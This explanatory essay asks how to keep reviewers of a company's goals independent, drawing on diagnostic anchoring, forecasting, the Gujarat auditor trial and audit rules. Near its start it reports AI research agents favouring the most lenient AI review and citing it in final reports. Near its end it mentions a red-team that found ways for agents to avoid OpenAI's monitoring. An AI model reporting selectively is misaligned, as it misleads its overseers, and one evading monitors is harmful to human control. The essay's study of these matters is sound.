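In the closest example to a real project under AI review, researchers gave AI agents questions that human experts had spent months answering, and judged the papers the agents wrote. According to Research & Development World, the agents had a budget of $3,000 and could send drafts to AI review tools. The tools flagged some of the problems that human experts later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them and continued with unpromising lines of research.

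The reviews were also too mild. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's review of its own work never recommended acceptance, but mostly returned a "weak reject" for work that the human experts rejected outright. When the review tools disagreed, the agents gave most weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. Neither agent spent even half of its budget, so a shortage of money doesn't explain this. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

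This is a small piece of evidence. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' own essay, points out that the study covered just two papers and that the experts knew an AI had written them. The experts may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The human researchers' original questions were fine, but the agents chose the wrong direction for answering them. That mistake lies somewhere between an execution error and a flawed goal.

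Even so, the same problem would arise at the pump company. The agents received the criticism of their own projects and decided how much of it to believe. If the purchasing agent collects the reviews of the 15% target and summarizes them in its quarterly report, the director may hear mainly about the most favorable one. The director should read each review before the agent summarizes it.

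## What to show the reviewer, and when

Someone has to decide what goes into the reviewer's file, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI model. A reviewer who sees only the instruction to cut the valve price by 15% won't know about the flooded basements, and may object to things the company does for good reason. But if the file also includes the director's case for the target, the reviewer will read on the first page that suppliers earn 25%, and may come to believe it.

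More context should make the reviewer more likely to see the flaw but less likely to be free of the mistake, and the catch formula multiplies these two chances. The outsider in the earlier table had a 0.6 chance of seeing the flaw and a 0.7 chance of not sharing the mistake, which gives 0.42. If reading the director's case raised the first chance to 0.8 but cut the second to 0.5, the product would be 0.40, so the extra reading would not have helped.

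Background information seems to help. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel of pathologists judged 99 moles and melanomas from the tissue alone, then again as the researchers added information about the patient. The whole panel agreed on 36 cases at first and 51 with the added information. But pathologists can agree and still be wrong, as those who all graded moles too mildly were, and the panel reached a consensus diagnosis almost as often without the extra information (89 cases) as with it (91).

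### Seeing somebody else's verdict

Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012), in *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, asked 172 orthopedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel to choose treatments for eight invented cases. Some of them also learned what another physician had recommended. Surgeons who learned that the other physician had suggested an intervention had about 44% higher odds of choosing a more interventionist treatment than surgeons who weren't given an opinion. The neurologists showed no clear shift, and experience made no difference in either specialty. The cases had no established correct answers, so the surgeons may have been sensibly treating a colleague's opinion as evidence.

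Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, did have an answer key. They asked 149 specialists to grade 18 skin biopsies each on a five-step severity scale. At least a year later, the specialists graded the same biopsies again, this time seeing another pathologist's diagnosis for some of them. Each diagnosis shown was real, but more or less severe than the specialist's own earlier grade. Compared with seeing no diagnosis, seeing a more severe one made specialists 52% more likely to raise their grade, and seeing a less severe one made them 38% more likely to lower it.

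Nearly a third of the participants said beforehand that first opinions didn't influence them at all, according to The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?* Their opinions shifted in much the same way as the others', so a reviewer's assurance that they can read the director's case and stay objective is weak evidence that they will.

Being right the first time didn't seem to protect participants either. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that seeing a more severe first diagnosis nearly doubled the chance that participants would raise a grade that had been correct, and increased it by 46% when their grade had been wrong. The gap between those two figures may be chance. Elmore concludes that knowing the first diagnosis lowers accuracy, and that second readers shouldn't see it. The trial does show that experts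 will abandon a correct judgment for a colleague's incorrect one, but it doesn't quite establish Elmore's conclusion, because anyone who had been right the first time could only see a wrong diagnosis. In ordinary practice, the first diagnosis would often confirm a correct reading or fix a mistaken one.

Part of the reason is social deference. Elmore told The Medical Republic that clinicians who know the first diagnosis want to support the person who made it and avoid upsetting them. A reviewer could feel more pressure to defer to the director of a pump company, who has more power over them than an unnamed pathologist does.

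Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed the records of 1.1 million women from routine breast screening in England, where some centers hid the first reader's decision from the second and others didn't. Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader recalled her too in 74.7% of cases if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way.

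This is mildly good news for goal reviews, because a principal who sets a goal has in effect cleared it, and the English readers seem to have ignored clearances. But most mammograms are clear, so a clearance gives the second reader little information, and it doesn't come with several pages of argument. Elmore's participants also moved towards milder diagnoses. And Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which hiding the first decision raised the share of cancers found from 76% to 83%, which is hard to explain if clearances have no influence. Hiding it also led to more biopsies of harmless lumps. In England the rate of cancers found was about the same whether or not the first decision was hidden, perhaps because another reader or a group settled every disagreement.

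The first reader's standing also seems to matter. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examines a Scottish service in which second readers start without the first opinion but can choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. This had no detectable effect on how many cancers the pairs found, but the study covered only 11 readers and couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion. The finding is still a reason to leave the director's name and seniority out of the file for as long as possible.

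### The earnings forecasters

The director already has an opinion and wants a second one that adds to it. So how good the two opinions are together matters more than how good the reviewer's is alone. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, measured the individual and combined accuracy of forecasts on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs predict companies' quarterly earnings.

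Users could normally see everyone else's forecasts and the average before making their own. In 2015 the site hid these from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one that another user, who could see the page, had made within 24 hours. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was closer to the truth in 62 of 103 earnings announcements, compared with about 51 expected by chance.

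An identity explains how both can be true:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts around their average

Suppose a company is about to report earnings of 10 cents a share. One forecaster says 6 and another, working alone, says 13. Their average is 9.5, half a cent off. If the second forecaster sees the 6 and moves to 8, that forecast misses by 2 cents instead of 3, but the average drops to 7 and misses by 3 cents. In the identity, the average squared error falls from 12.5 to 10, which helps, but the variance falls from 12.25 to 1, which does much more harm.

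A reviewer who reads the director's case first may write a better report but be less useful to the director. If the company rates reviewers by how often they are right, they have a reason to read the case first.

Seniority also had an effect here. Users gave less weight to their own information when the page included forecasts by influential users, those whose forecasts other people looked at most. The influential users were no more accurate than the others.

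The blind users could see the company's past earnings and even the consensus of Wall Street analysts, and lacked only the judgments of other people on the site. A reviewer can likewise have a lot of background without seeing the verdict. Much of the conflict between context and independence comes from putting the background and the verdict in the same document.

The results convinced Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from each user until they had made their own. In the year after the change, Estimize's average forecast beat Wall Street's average 64% of the time, up from 57% before the experiment.

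### What an outsider can tell about someone else's goal

Hiding the director's reasoning makes sense only if an outsider can judge the target without it. The most relevant research is about deadlines. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need about 34 days and took about 56.

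In a later experiment, 123 observers predicted when other students would finish a computer assignment. Each observer saw one student's deadline and prediction, plus that student's plans, record on earlier assignments, or both. The students predicted 5.5 days on average, the observers predicted 8.5, and the assignments took 6.8. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's record when they explained their thinking, compared with 2% of the students. Observers were also much more likely to think about what might go wrong.

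But the observers were no more accurate. They were too pessimistic by 1.7 days, and the students were too optimistic by 1.3. *Planning Fallacy*, a forum post that cites this research, advises people to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took and to believe the answer, however long it sounds. These observers weren't experienced, so a professional might do better, but the experiment is a good reason to combine the insider's and outsider's views rather than rely on the outsider's alone. Averaging the two groups' predictions gives 7.0 days, which is very close to the actual time, although individual pairs would still have missed by more.

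The observers' advantage may come from what they looked at rather than from their distance from the task. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones also compared people doing a task with people watching it, and they link errors in estimating time to memory (*Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*). If that is right, a written record of past projects might help the director as much as an outsider would. But Buehler and colleagues found that students ignored such records unless they had to work out how the past applied to the present task, whereas observers used them without prompting.

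Reading the insider's plans may have weakened this advantage slightly. Observers who saw only the plans predicted 8.0 days, and those who saw only the past record predicted 8.8, but a difference this small could be chance.

An assignment has a finishing date that anyone can check, whereas some flaws in the valve target depend on what the company wants. Extending the deadline results to all five flaws therefore takes some guesswork:

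| Flaw in the target | What an outsider needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores repair costs | Repair records | Good |
| Suppliers earn 6%, not 25% | Suppliers' accounts | Good |
| A foundry has burned down | Current market reports | Good |
| It conflicts with keeping two suppliers | The company's other aims | Poor unless someone inside supplies them |
| Suppliers cut wages or dump waste | Information about their plants | Good at seeing the harm, poor at settling what the company should do about it |

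The director's reasoning adds little to the documents when the reviewer is checking for the first three flaws, and it may lead the reviewer to make the same mistake. To check for a conflict with other aims, the reviewer needs to ask people inside the company, though often someone other than the director.

### Showing the file in stages

Forensic scientists have the same problem, and their answer is to delay giving the examiner the context. In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed this for DNA tests. When a sample is damaged or mixes several people's DNA, the analyst has to decide which genetic markers are present, and knowing a suspect's profile can influence that decision. Under the proposal, the analyst first interprets the crime sample and writes down which markers would include or exclude a person. The analyst then sees the profiles of people whose DNA is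 expected in the sample, such as the victim, and records the interpretation again, with an estimate of how common a match would be. The analyst sees the suspect's profile last. A case manager who knows the full case decides what to test and keeps irrelevant information from the analyst.

Analysts could still change their first interpretation as much as they liked if they recorded the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that a record makes bias easier to spot but doesn't remove it. They suggested that examiners also record how confident they are at the start. An examiner could then easily justify changing a tentative judgment, but changing a confident one might require a blind review by another examiner. A laboratory could also let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. A later version of the method, described in *Evaluating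 the validity of testimony*, also orders the rest of the information, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

There is less evidence that this procedure works than its popularity suggests. The biologist Jeffrey Wells replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how common the bias was in DNA work, and that nobody would know afterwards whether the procedure had helped. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, pointed out that several of the studies Krane and colleagues relied on had tested students rather than working examiners. The evidence for the bias itself is stronger now. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found it in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines, but those studies don't establish that the procedure reduces it.

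The Estimize pilot comes closer to testing whether writing down a view first keeps it independent. Users made a blind forecast, then saw the page of other users' forecasts and could revise at once. Da and Huang estimate that seeing the page moved forecasts about half of the way towards the average. For 10 of the 13 companies, the revised forecasts were individually more accurate than the blind ones. But the average of the revised forecasts was worse for 10 companies and better for only two. So committing to a view in writing didn't stop people from drifting towards the crowd. Keeping the first version preserved the value of their independent opinions. A director who reviews in stages should read both verdicts and not treat the later one as a correction of the earlier one.

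Adapted to a goal, the procedure might run as follows:

1. Someone other than the director collects the facts, such as suppliers' accounts, bids, repair records and market reports, and adds any written list of the company's aims.
2. The reviewer answers a few factual questions before seeing the target, such as what valve makers earn.
3. The reviewer sees the goal and writes a verdict of "continue", "change" or "stop", listing each objection with its evidence and a level of confidence.
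4. The reviewer receives the director's reasons, with documents first and arguments last.
5. The reviewer writes another verdict and explains every objection that they have added, dropped or softened, naming the new fact responsible.
6. The director reads both verdicts.

If the director collected the facts, they would probably include the trade magazine but might not include the cost sheets. The purchasing agent shouldn't write the summary either. If it says the task is "on track", that is also a verdict, and people give weight to a machine's verdict even when it is meaningless. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought two faces looked more alike when told that software had found them similar, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

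Hiding the director's reasons from the reviewer isn't enough, because the goal itself gives away part of the director's belief. A 15% target implies that suppliers can afford a 15% cut. Dror and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with handwriting samples, where the examiner can't study the letters without reading the words. The director can deal with this problem by asking the reviewer about margins before showing the target. With an AI reviewer, the director can do this by adding the files to the conversation one stage at a time.

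### The valve target, stage by stage

Suppose the company asks a retired foundry accountant to review the target in April. The accountant first estimates from three suppliers' accounts that valve makers earn 5% to 8%, then sees the target and writes "change", with two objections. The accountant is highly confident that a supplier would lose money at $8.50, because a valve costs about $9.40 to make. The second objection, marked low confidence, is that the agent should be looking for savings on motors, since the company spends five times as much on them as on valves.

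The director gives reasons and a signed contract that fixes motor prices until the end of next year. The accountant reads the contract and drops the objection about motors. This is right because the contract is a fact that was missing from the file, and it fully answers the objection.

On margins, the director writes that suppliers always plead poverty, that the leading trade magazine puts margins at 25%, and that the director saw similar margins while working for a valve maker. Although the accountant has never bought a valve, it would be a mistake to defer to the director's knowledge of the market and soften "suppliers would lose money" to "supplier margins are worth monitoring", because nothing in the director's reply explains why three sets of accounts show much lower profits.

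The procedure can't stop the accountant from giving way, but it makes it easy to see when that happens. On the motors, the accountant can cite a new fact, the contract, but on the margins only a magazine figure that contradicts the accounts without explaining them. Because the accountant made the original objection with high confidence, withdrawing it would also send the question to another reviewer, who would see the accounts and the magazine's survey but not the director's argument or the accountant's verdicts. The objection could still be wrong, and the accountant should drop it if the director shows that the three suppliers lose money on pipes and make it back on valves.

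The reasons can also reveal a flaw. Suppose the director mentions that the head of operations likes to keep two valve suppliers in business, an aim nobody had listed. The accountant can now add that the target lets the agent give every order to the cheapest supplier. The accountant would not have raised this objection after seeing only the first file.

How much the director's word should count depends on what the objection is about. If the accountant thinks a second supplier is a waste of money and the company wants one anyway, the company gets to decide, but its preference can't settle what suppliers earn or whether the foundry may dump waste in the river.

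## Who appoints, pays and replaces the reviewer

The accountant who reviewed the valve target did not drop an unwelcome objection about supplier margins. If the director chose the accountant, pays them from the purchasing budget and decides whether to rehire them in July, the accountant could lose a client by objecting. Suppose the accountant earns $5,000 per quarterly review and hopes to keep the work for three more years, for a total of $60,000. If objecting lowers the chance of keeping the work from 90% to 60%, the accountant loses $18,000 in expected income, more than three times the fee for one review.

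Pressure like this can lead to capture, where the reviewer sides with the people under review. In the catch formula, capture mainly lowers the chance that the reviewer reports a flaw, although a reviewer who has come to share the director's interests may also stop seeing it. The best test of whether a different arrangement helps involved factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

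Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and sends a report to the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try something else. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them carried on as before, and the other 233, chosen at random, came under a new system with four parts:

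1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

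Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Plant hired the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

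"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of dust readings as over the limit, while 59% were over it in the repeat measurements. Many of these auditors probably never took the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000.

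Roughly 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plant that were missing, the drop in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large. The new system also changed how the same firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors. Firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant they had been assigned to than at a plant that had hired them.

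About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were real.

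Honest reports put the dirtiest plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten. If it had ignored the reports, honest auditing would probably have reduced river pollution much less.

### Why the four parts are hard to separate

The experiment doesn't establish which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together and had too few plants to test each one alone. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little if the plant can still choose its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. A higher fee does little if nobody checks the readings, because the auditor can keep the fee and take a bribe as well. Random assignment does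 little if the fee is too low to pay for any measurements.

There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, accuracy pay and rechecking. Reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. That suggests the pay had an effect of its own, unless something else changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at the plants that had hired them directly, perhaps because they realized somebody might check there too.

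False audit reports were common in Gujarat even though the rules already sounded strict. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. A three-year limit doesn't remove an auditor's incentive to please the plant when the plant picks the next auditor and other plants are looking for a lenient one.

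The pump company could copy most of these arrangements. The head of finance could choose the accountant, agree the fee before the review starts, and pay it from a budget that the director doesn't control. Somebody else could occasionally reread the suppliers' accounts to check the accountant's margin estimate.

Drawing the reviewer at random is harder. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could measure dust, but only two or three people may know enough about foundry costs to judge the valve target. The head of finance could list everyone qualified and draw a name at random, which would at least stop the director from choosing the most agreeable person.

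Paying for accuracy is also less widely useful here, because the company can check a margin estimate against the accounts but has no similar way to check whether a second supplier is worth the extra cost. A bonus that depended on the director later agreeing with the reviewer would bring back the problem the company was trying to remove.

The experiment also left open who should pay. The researchers raised the money for the central pool and the plants got their audits free, so the results don't show whether plants would have accepted a levy. A company can set aside a review budget more easily than a state can impose a new charge. But when the principal owns the company, nobody above them can hold the budget. An owner could pay for a year of reviews in advance and give up the right to cancel, though the reviewer might still go easy on them in the hope of a second year.

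### Capture without bribery

The Gujarat auditors who made up readings must have known they were doing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that capture usually works differently. They describe a process of "moral seduction", in which pressures to favor the client build so gradually that most professionals don't notice and still sincerely believe they are impartial.

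The pressures come from three ties between American auditors and their clients. Managers could hire and fire the auditor, and companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Auditors often later took jobs at the companies they had audited. And audit firms sold clients other services, which by 1999 brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits. Moore and colleagues add, against DeAngelo's case for big firms, that the career of the partner in charge of an account often depends on that client even when the firm doesn't.

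People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it. They are also more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves. This matters for auditors, who assess accounts the client drew up, and equally for a reviewer who receives a finished target. The accountant might never have proposed a 15% price cut but could still find reasons to approve the director's figure.

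Capture can then deepen gradually. Moore and colleagues offer a hypothesis about how the audit firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They imagine an auditor who accepts a borderline accounting practice in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets it pass because an objection would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it before the next audit, and by the fourth the two are covering it up together. This is also escalation of commitment, in this case by the reviewer. An accountant who approved the valve target in January has a reason to approve it again in April, because objecting would cast doubt on the first approval.

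Telling reviewers they will have to justify their conclusions doesn't necessarily help, because people who must justify themselves to someone whose views they know tend to find reasons for agreeing with that person. Moore and colleagues recommend making auditors answerable to people whose expertise they respect and whose opinions they can't easily guess. At the pump company, that might be a board member with manufacturing experience who has never commented on the target.

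That person also needs enough authority. Arthur Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's top management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

The evidence for this account was incomplete in 2006. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there was only indirect evidence that hiring and firing decisions damage audits, and that studies of consulting fees had conflicting results. The accounting researcher Mark Nelson wanted more data before any reform. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reforming, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect itself.

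The missing experiment was later run in Gujarat, and its results favor reform. But an environmental audit there could cost less than taking the measurements it was supposed to report, so the market was probably much more corrupt than company auditing in the United States. A similar reform might achieve less where auditors do the work but slant their judgments.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested that milder form of capture in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They found that ties to an interested party swayed people's private judgments as well as their public ones, even when people had clear incentives to be objective. This helps to explain why accuracy pay might work for pollution readings but not for opinions. An auditor who is inventing numbers can stop, but a reviewer who believes a biased opinion doesn't see anything to correct. A company that wants an honest view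 of a goal should therefore worry more about who appoints the reviewer than about how to design a bonus.

### What the rules for auditors require

The United States rewrote its auditing rules after Enron, in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It banned audit firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and it created a regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It also required the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years, although the firm can stay indefinitely.

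Moore and colleagues thought these changes improved the appearance of independence more than its substance. The ban did not cover tax services, the PCAOB could grant exemptions case by case, and a new partner from the same firm has the same fees to protect.

The European Union goes further and makes companies change firms. A listed company, bank or other "public-interest entity" can keep an audit firm for at most ten years, and member states can set a shorter limit (*Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*, Better Regulation's reproduction of the current law). According to the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, the limit can rise to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or to 24 if it appoints more than one auditor. The regulation also makes the main partners leave the audit after seven years and stay away for three.

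| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Lead partner must change | After 5 years | After 7 years |
| Audit firm must change | Never | After 10 years, or up to 24 with extensions |
| Other services to audit clients | Listed services banned | Some banned, fees from the rest capped |

In both systems, unlike in Gujarat, the company under audit still selects the audit firm and pays its fee, even if independent directors make the choice. A committee of directors is less involved in preparing the accounts than the finance chief is, but it is still part of the company.

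These basic rules did not change in 2025 or 2026, but American regulators have begun to review the details. Kurt Hohl, chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described a three-step plan in the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). The SEC would update its guidance, work with the PCAOB to align their independence rules, and then perhaps propose changes to its own rules, in 2027 at the earliest. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) quotes Hohl's view that the PCAOB doesn't need independence rules of its own.

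Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, denies that the review of auditor independence rules means weaker standards. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that one reason for the review was a complaint from the chair and a member of one company's audit committee that the rules left the company with no choice of auditor. Large multinationals need one of the few firms that work worldwide, and a firm can't audit a company while selling it services that the rules ban its auditor from providing.

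Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a June 2026 proposal to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the SEC approved amendments to the quality control standard on 2 November, to take effect on 15 December. The expert would have been another reviewer chosen and paid by the firm under review, so by Moore and colleagues' argument the requirement offered only modest protection.

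Commissioner Albuquerque said in 2025 that the European Commission saw no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules (*Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque*, 2025). The commissioner wanted more consistent supervision instead, since some national regulators can seize documents and others can't. The Commission consulted on this in April 2026 (Forvis Mazars, *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?*, 2026).

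Based on feedback from people in the field, Albuquerque credits the rules with better audits and more competition. ECMI's *A decade of EU audit reform* is less positive about competition, because the number of audit firms has fallen and a few large ones still dominate. A company that has to change firms every ten years may have only two or three realistic replacements.

### Whether to replace the reviewer regularly

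Replacing a reviewer on a fixed schedule should limit capture, because each reviewer has less time to grow close to the principal and fewer old approvals to defend. But each new reviewer has to learn everything from scratch.

In 2003 the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, studied whether companies should have to change audit firms. Most of the large audit firms and companies it surveyed expected more failed audits in the first years after a change, while the new auditor was still learning the business. The audit firms also expected the first year to cost them over 20% more. The office concluded that forced changes might not be the most efficient way to make auditors independent, given the expense and the loss of the old auditor's knowledge. The point that new auditors need time to learn the business is hard to dismiss, even though the audit firms had a reason to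 dislike forced changes, since they would lose long-standing clients.

Two decades of further research have not settled the matter. Cristina Florio reviewed 128 studies of mandatory auditor rotation, and their results were mixed.

In the United States, where only the audit partner has to change, the benefits look small. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used PCAOB data and found no sign that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh look. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found somewhat more benefit. Companies discovered more old misstatements after a change of partner, though new ones were no rarer.

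One explanation for these weak results is that partners don't become captured within five years. Another is that the new partner works for the same firm and wants to keep the same client, so the change ends the friendship but not the financial incentive. Gipper and colleagues also think audit firms work hard to make the handover smooth. A smooth handover protects audit quality, but it may also pass on the old partner's opinions.

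Banks offer a cleaner comparison, because the bank, not the borrower, chooses the loan officer. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank that regularly reassigned its officers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about whether the borrower would repay. Admitting a problem harmed an officer's career less than having a successor expose it. The new bank chiefs in India acted on bad loans after they took over, but in this bank officers reported more honestly just because they expected a successor.

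Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2021), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied compulsory rotation of loan officers and found a drawback. Performance suffered where the work depended on knowledge that is hard to write down. An officer who has dealt with a shopkeeper for years may know that they always pay late in the rainy season but do pay in the end, while the next officer sees only the late payments.

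The two bank studies are more compatible than they first appear. A successor can expose hidden bad news only if it shows up in something they can check, such as accounts or missed payments. Rotation therefore improves honesty most, and loses the least knowledge, when the important facts are in documents. If those facts are unwritten, the successor can't easily detect what the old reviewer hid and also has the most to relearn.

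A new reviewer of the valve target could therefore quickly check supplier margins and repair bills, but might need several meetings with the head of operations to understand how much a second supplier matters.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how long a reviewer might stay. Suppose that in the first review, a new reviewer has a 0.5 chance of seeing a flaw, and that this chance rises to 0.65, 0.75 and then 0.8 as they learn the business. Their chance of reporting a flaw they see starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.05 with each review as they grow closer to the director. The table gives the product of the two chances, averaged over the reviewer's term.

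| Reviews before replacement | Average chance of seeing and reporting a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 53% |

The best term is five reviews, but anything from three to eight does nearly as well. Bringing in a new person for every review does much worse. If good records let a newcomer start at 0.75 and reach 0.8 by the second review, the best term drops to two reviews and the average rises to 68%. So a company that wants to replace reviewers often should first improve its records.

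The calculation assumes that capture comes from the reviewer and director spending time together. If it comes from the director's power to choose and dismiss the reviewer, the chance that the reviewer will report a problem is low from the first day, and a replacement will face the same pressure. A fixed term reduces that pressure only if the director can't dismiss the reviewer early or reappoint them at the end. Even then, a reviewer who wants work elsewhere may worry about what the director will tell other companies.

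To reduce the loss of knowledge, the European Union regulation requires the outgoing audit firm to let its successor see its earlier reports to the company's audit committee. It also requires firms to replace their senior staff gradually instead of all at once. Both ideas suit a goal review, provided the new accountant sees the previous one's verdict only after writing their own.

### Outside evaluators of AI companies

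AI companies now face the same questions about the outsiders who test their models. A company generally decides who may examine an unreleased model, for how long and with how much access. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute are publicly funded, but they too have relied on companies agreeing to give them access.

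An evaluator that refuses fees removes one source of pressure, but a company can still reward or punish it by granting or withholding the access it needs to do its work. Staff also move between evaluators and laboratories, which was one of the three ties that worried Moore and colleagues, and someone who works for an evaluator may hope for a much better-paid job at the company under test.

Evaluators do publish bad news despite this. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training, when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

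The researchers publicly criticized OpenAI even though it had let them in, which is a good sign. But OpenAI chose to be examined. A company that expected an embarrassing report could decline, and nobody outside would know what the evaluators would have found. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by including every eligible plant.

Two proposals from late 2026 would put evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), along with compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have the government place its own evaluators there, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither proposal was law in early December.

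A resident evaluator should be better placed than a visiting one to notice a flawed goal. A visitor who tests a finished model for three weeks can find dangerous behavior, but a resident who attends the planning meetings can also learn what the company intends to train the model to do, and why.

Whether residents would report it depends on who appoints them. If the company picks them and can send them home, they have even more reason than visitors to stay on good terms with it. If the government appointed them, as in the SAFE AI Act, the company would lose that power and could not avoid examination by inviting nobody. Government appointment is also closer to what Duflo and colleagues tested, provided the company can't veto the people it is sent.

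Government appointment wouldn't prevent moral seduction, though. Residents would spend every day with the people they assess, share their technical interests and probably come to like them. European audit law has useful precautions. An inspector can't examine an audit firm until three years after leaving it, and regulators must have secure funding that audit firms can't influence. A levy on all the large AI companies, paid into a common fund, could meet the funding requirement if no company could reduce its share by complaining about an evaluator.

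A three-year wait would be harder to apply in AI, which changes so quickly that someone who left a laboratory three years ago may not understand current methods. Many of the people who do understand them work in laboratories now. European law addresses a similar shortage by letting audit regulators bring in outside experts, including practising auditors, who take no part in decisions. An AI regulator could likewise let recent laboratory staff explain how a system works while others decide what to report.

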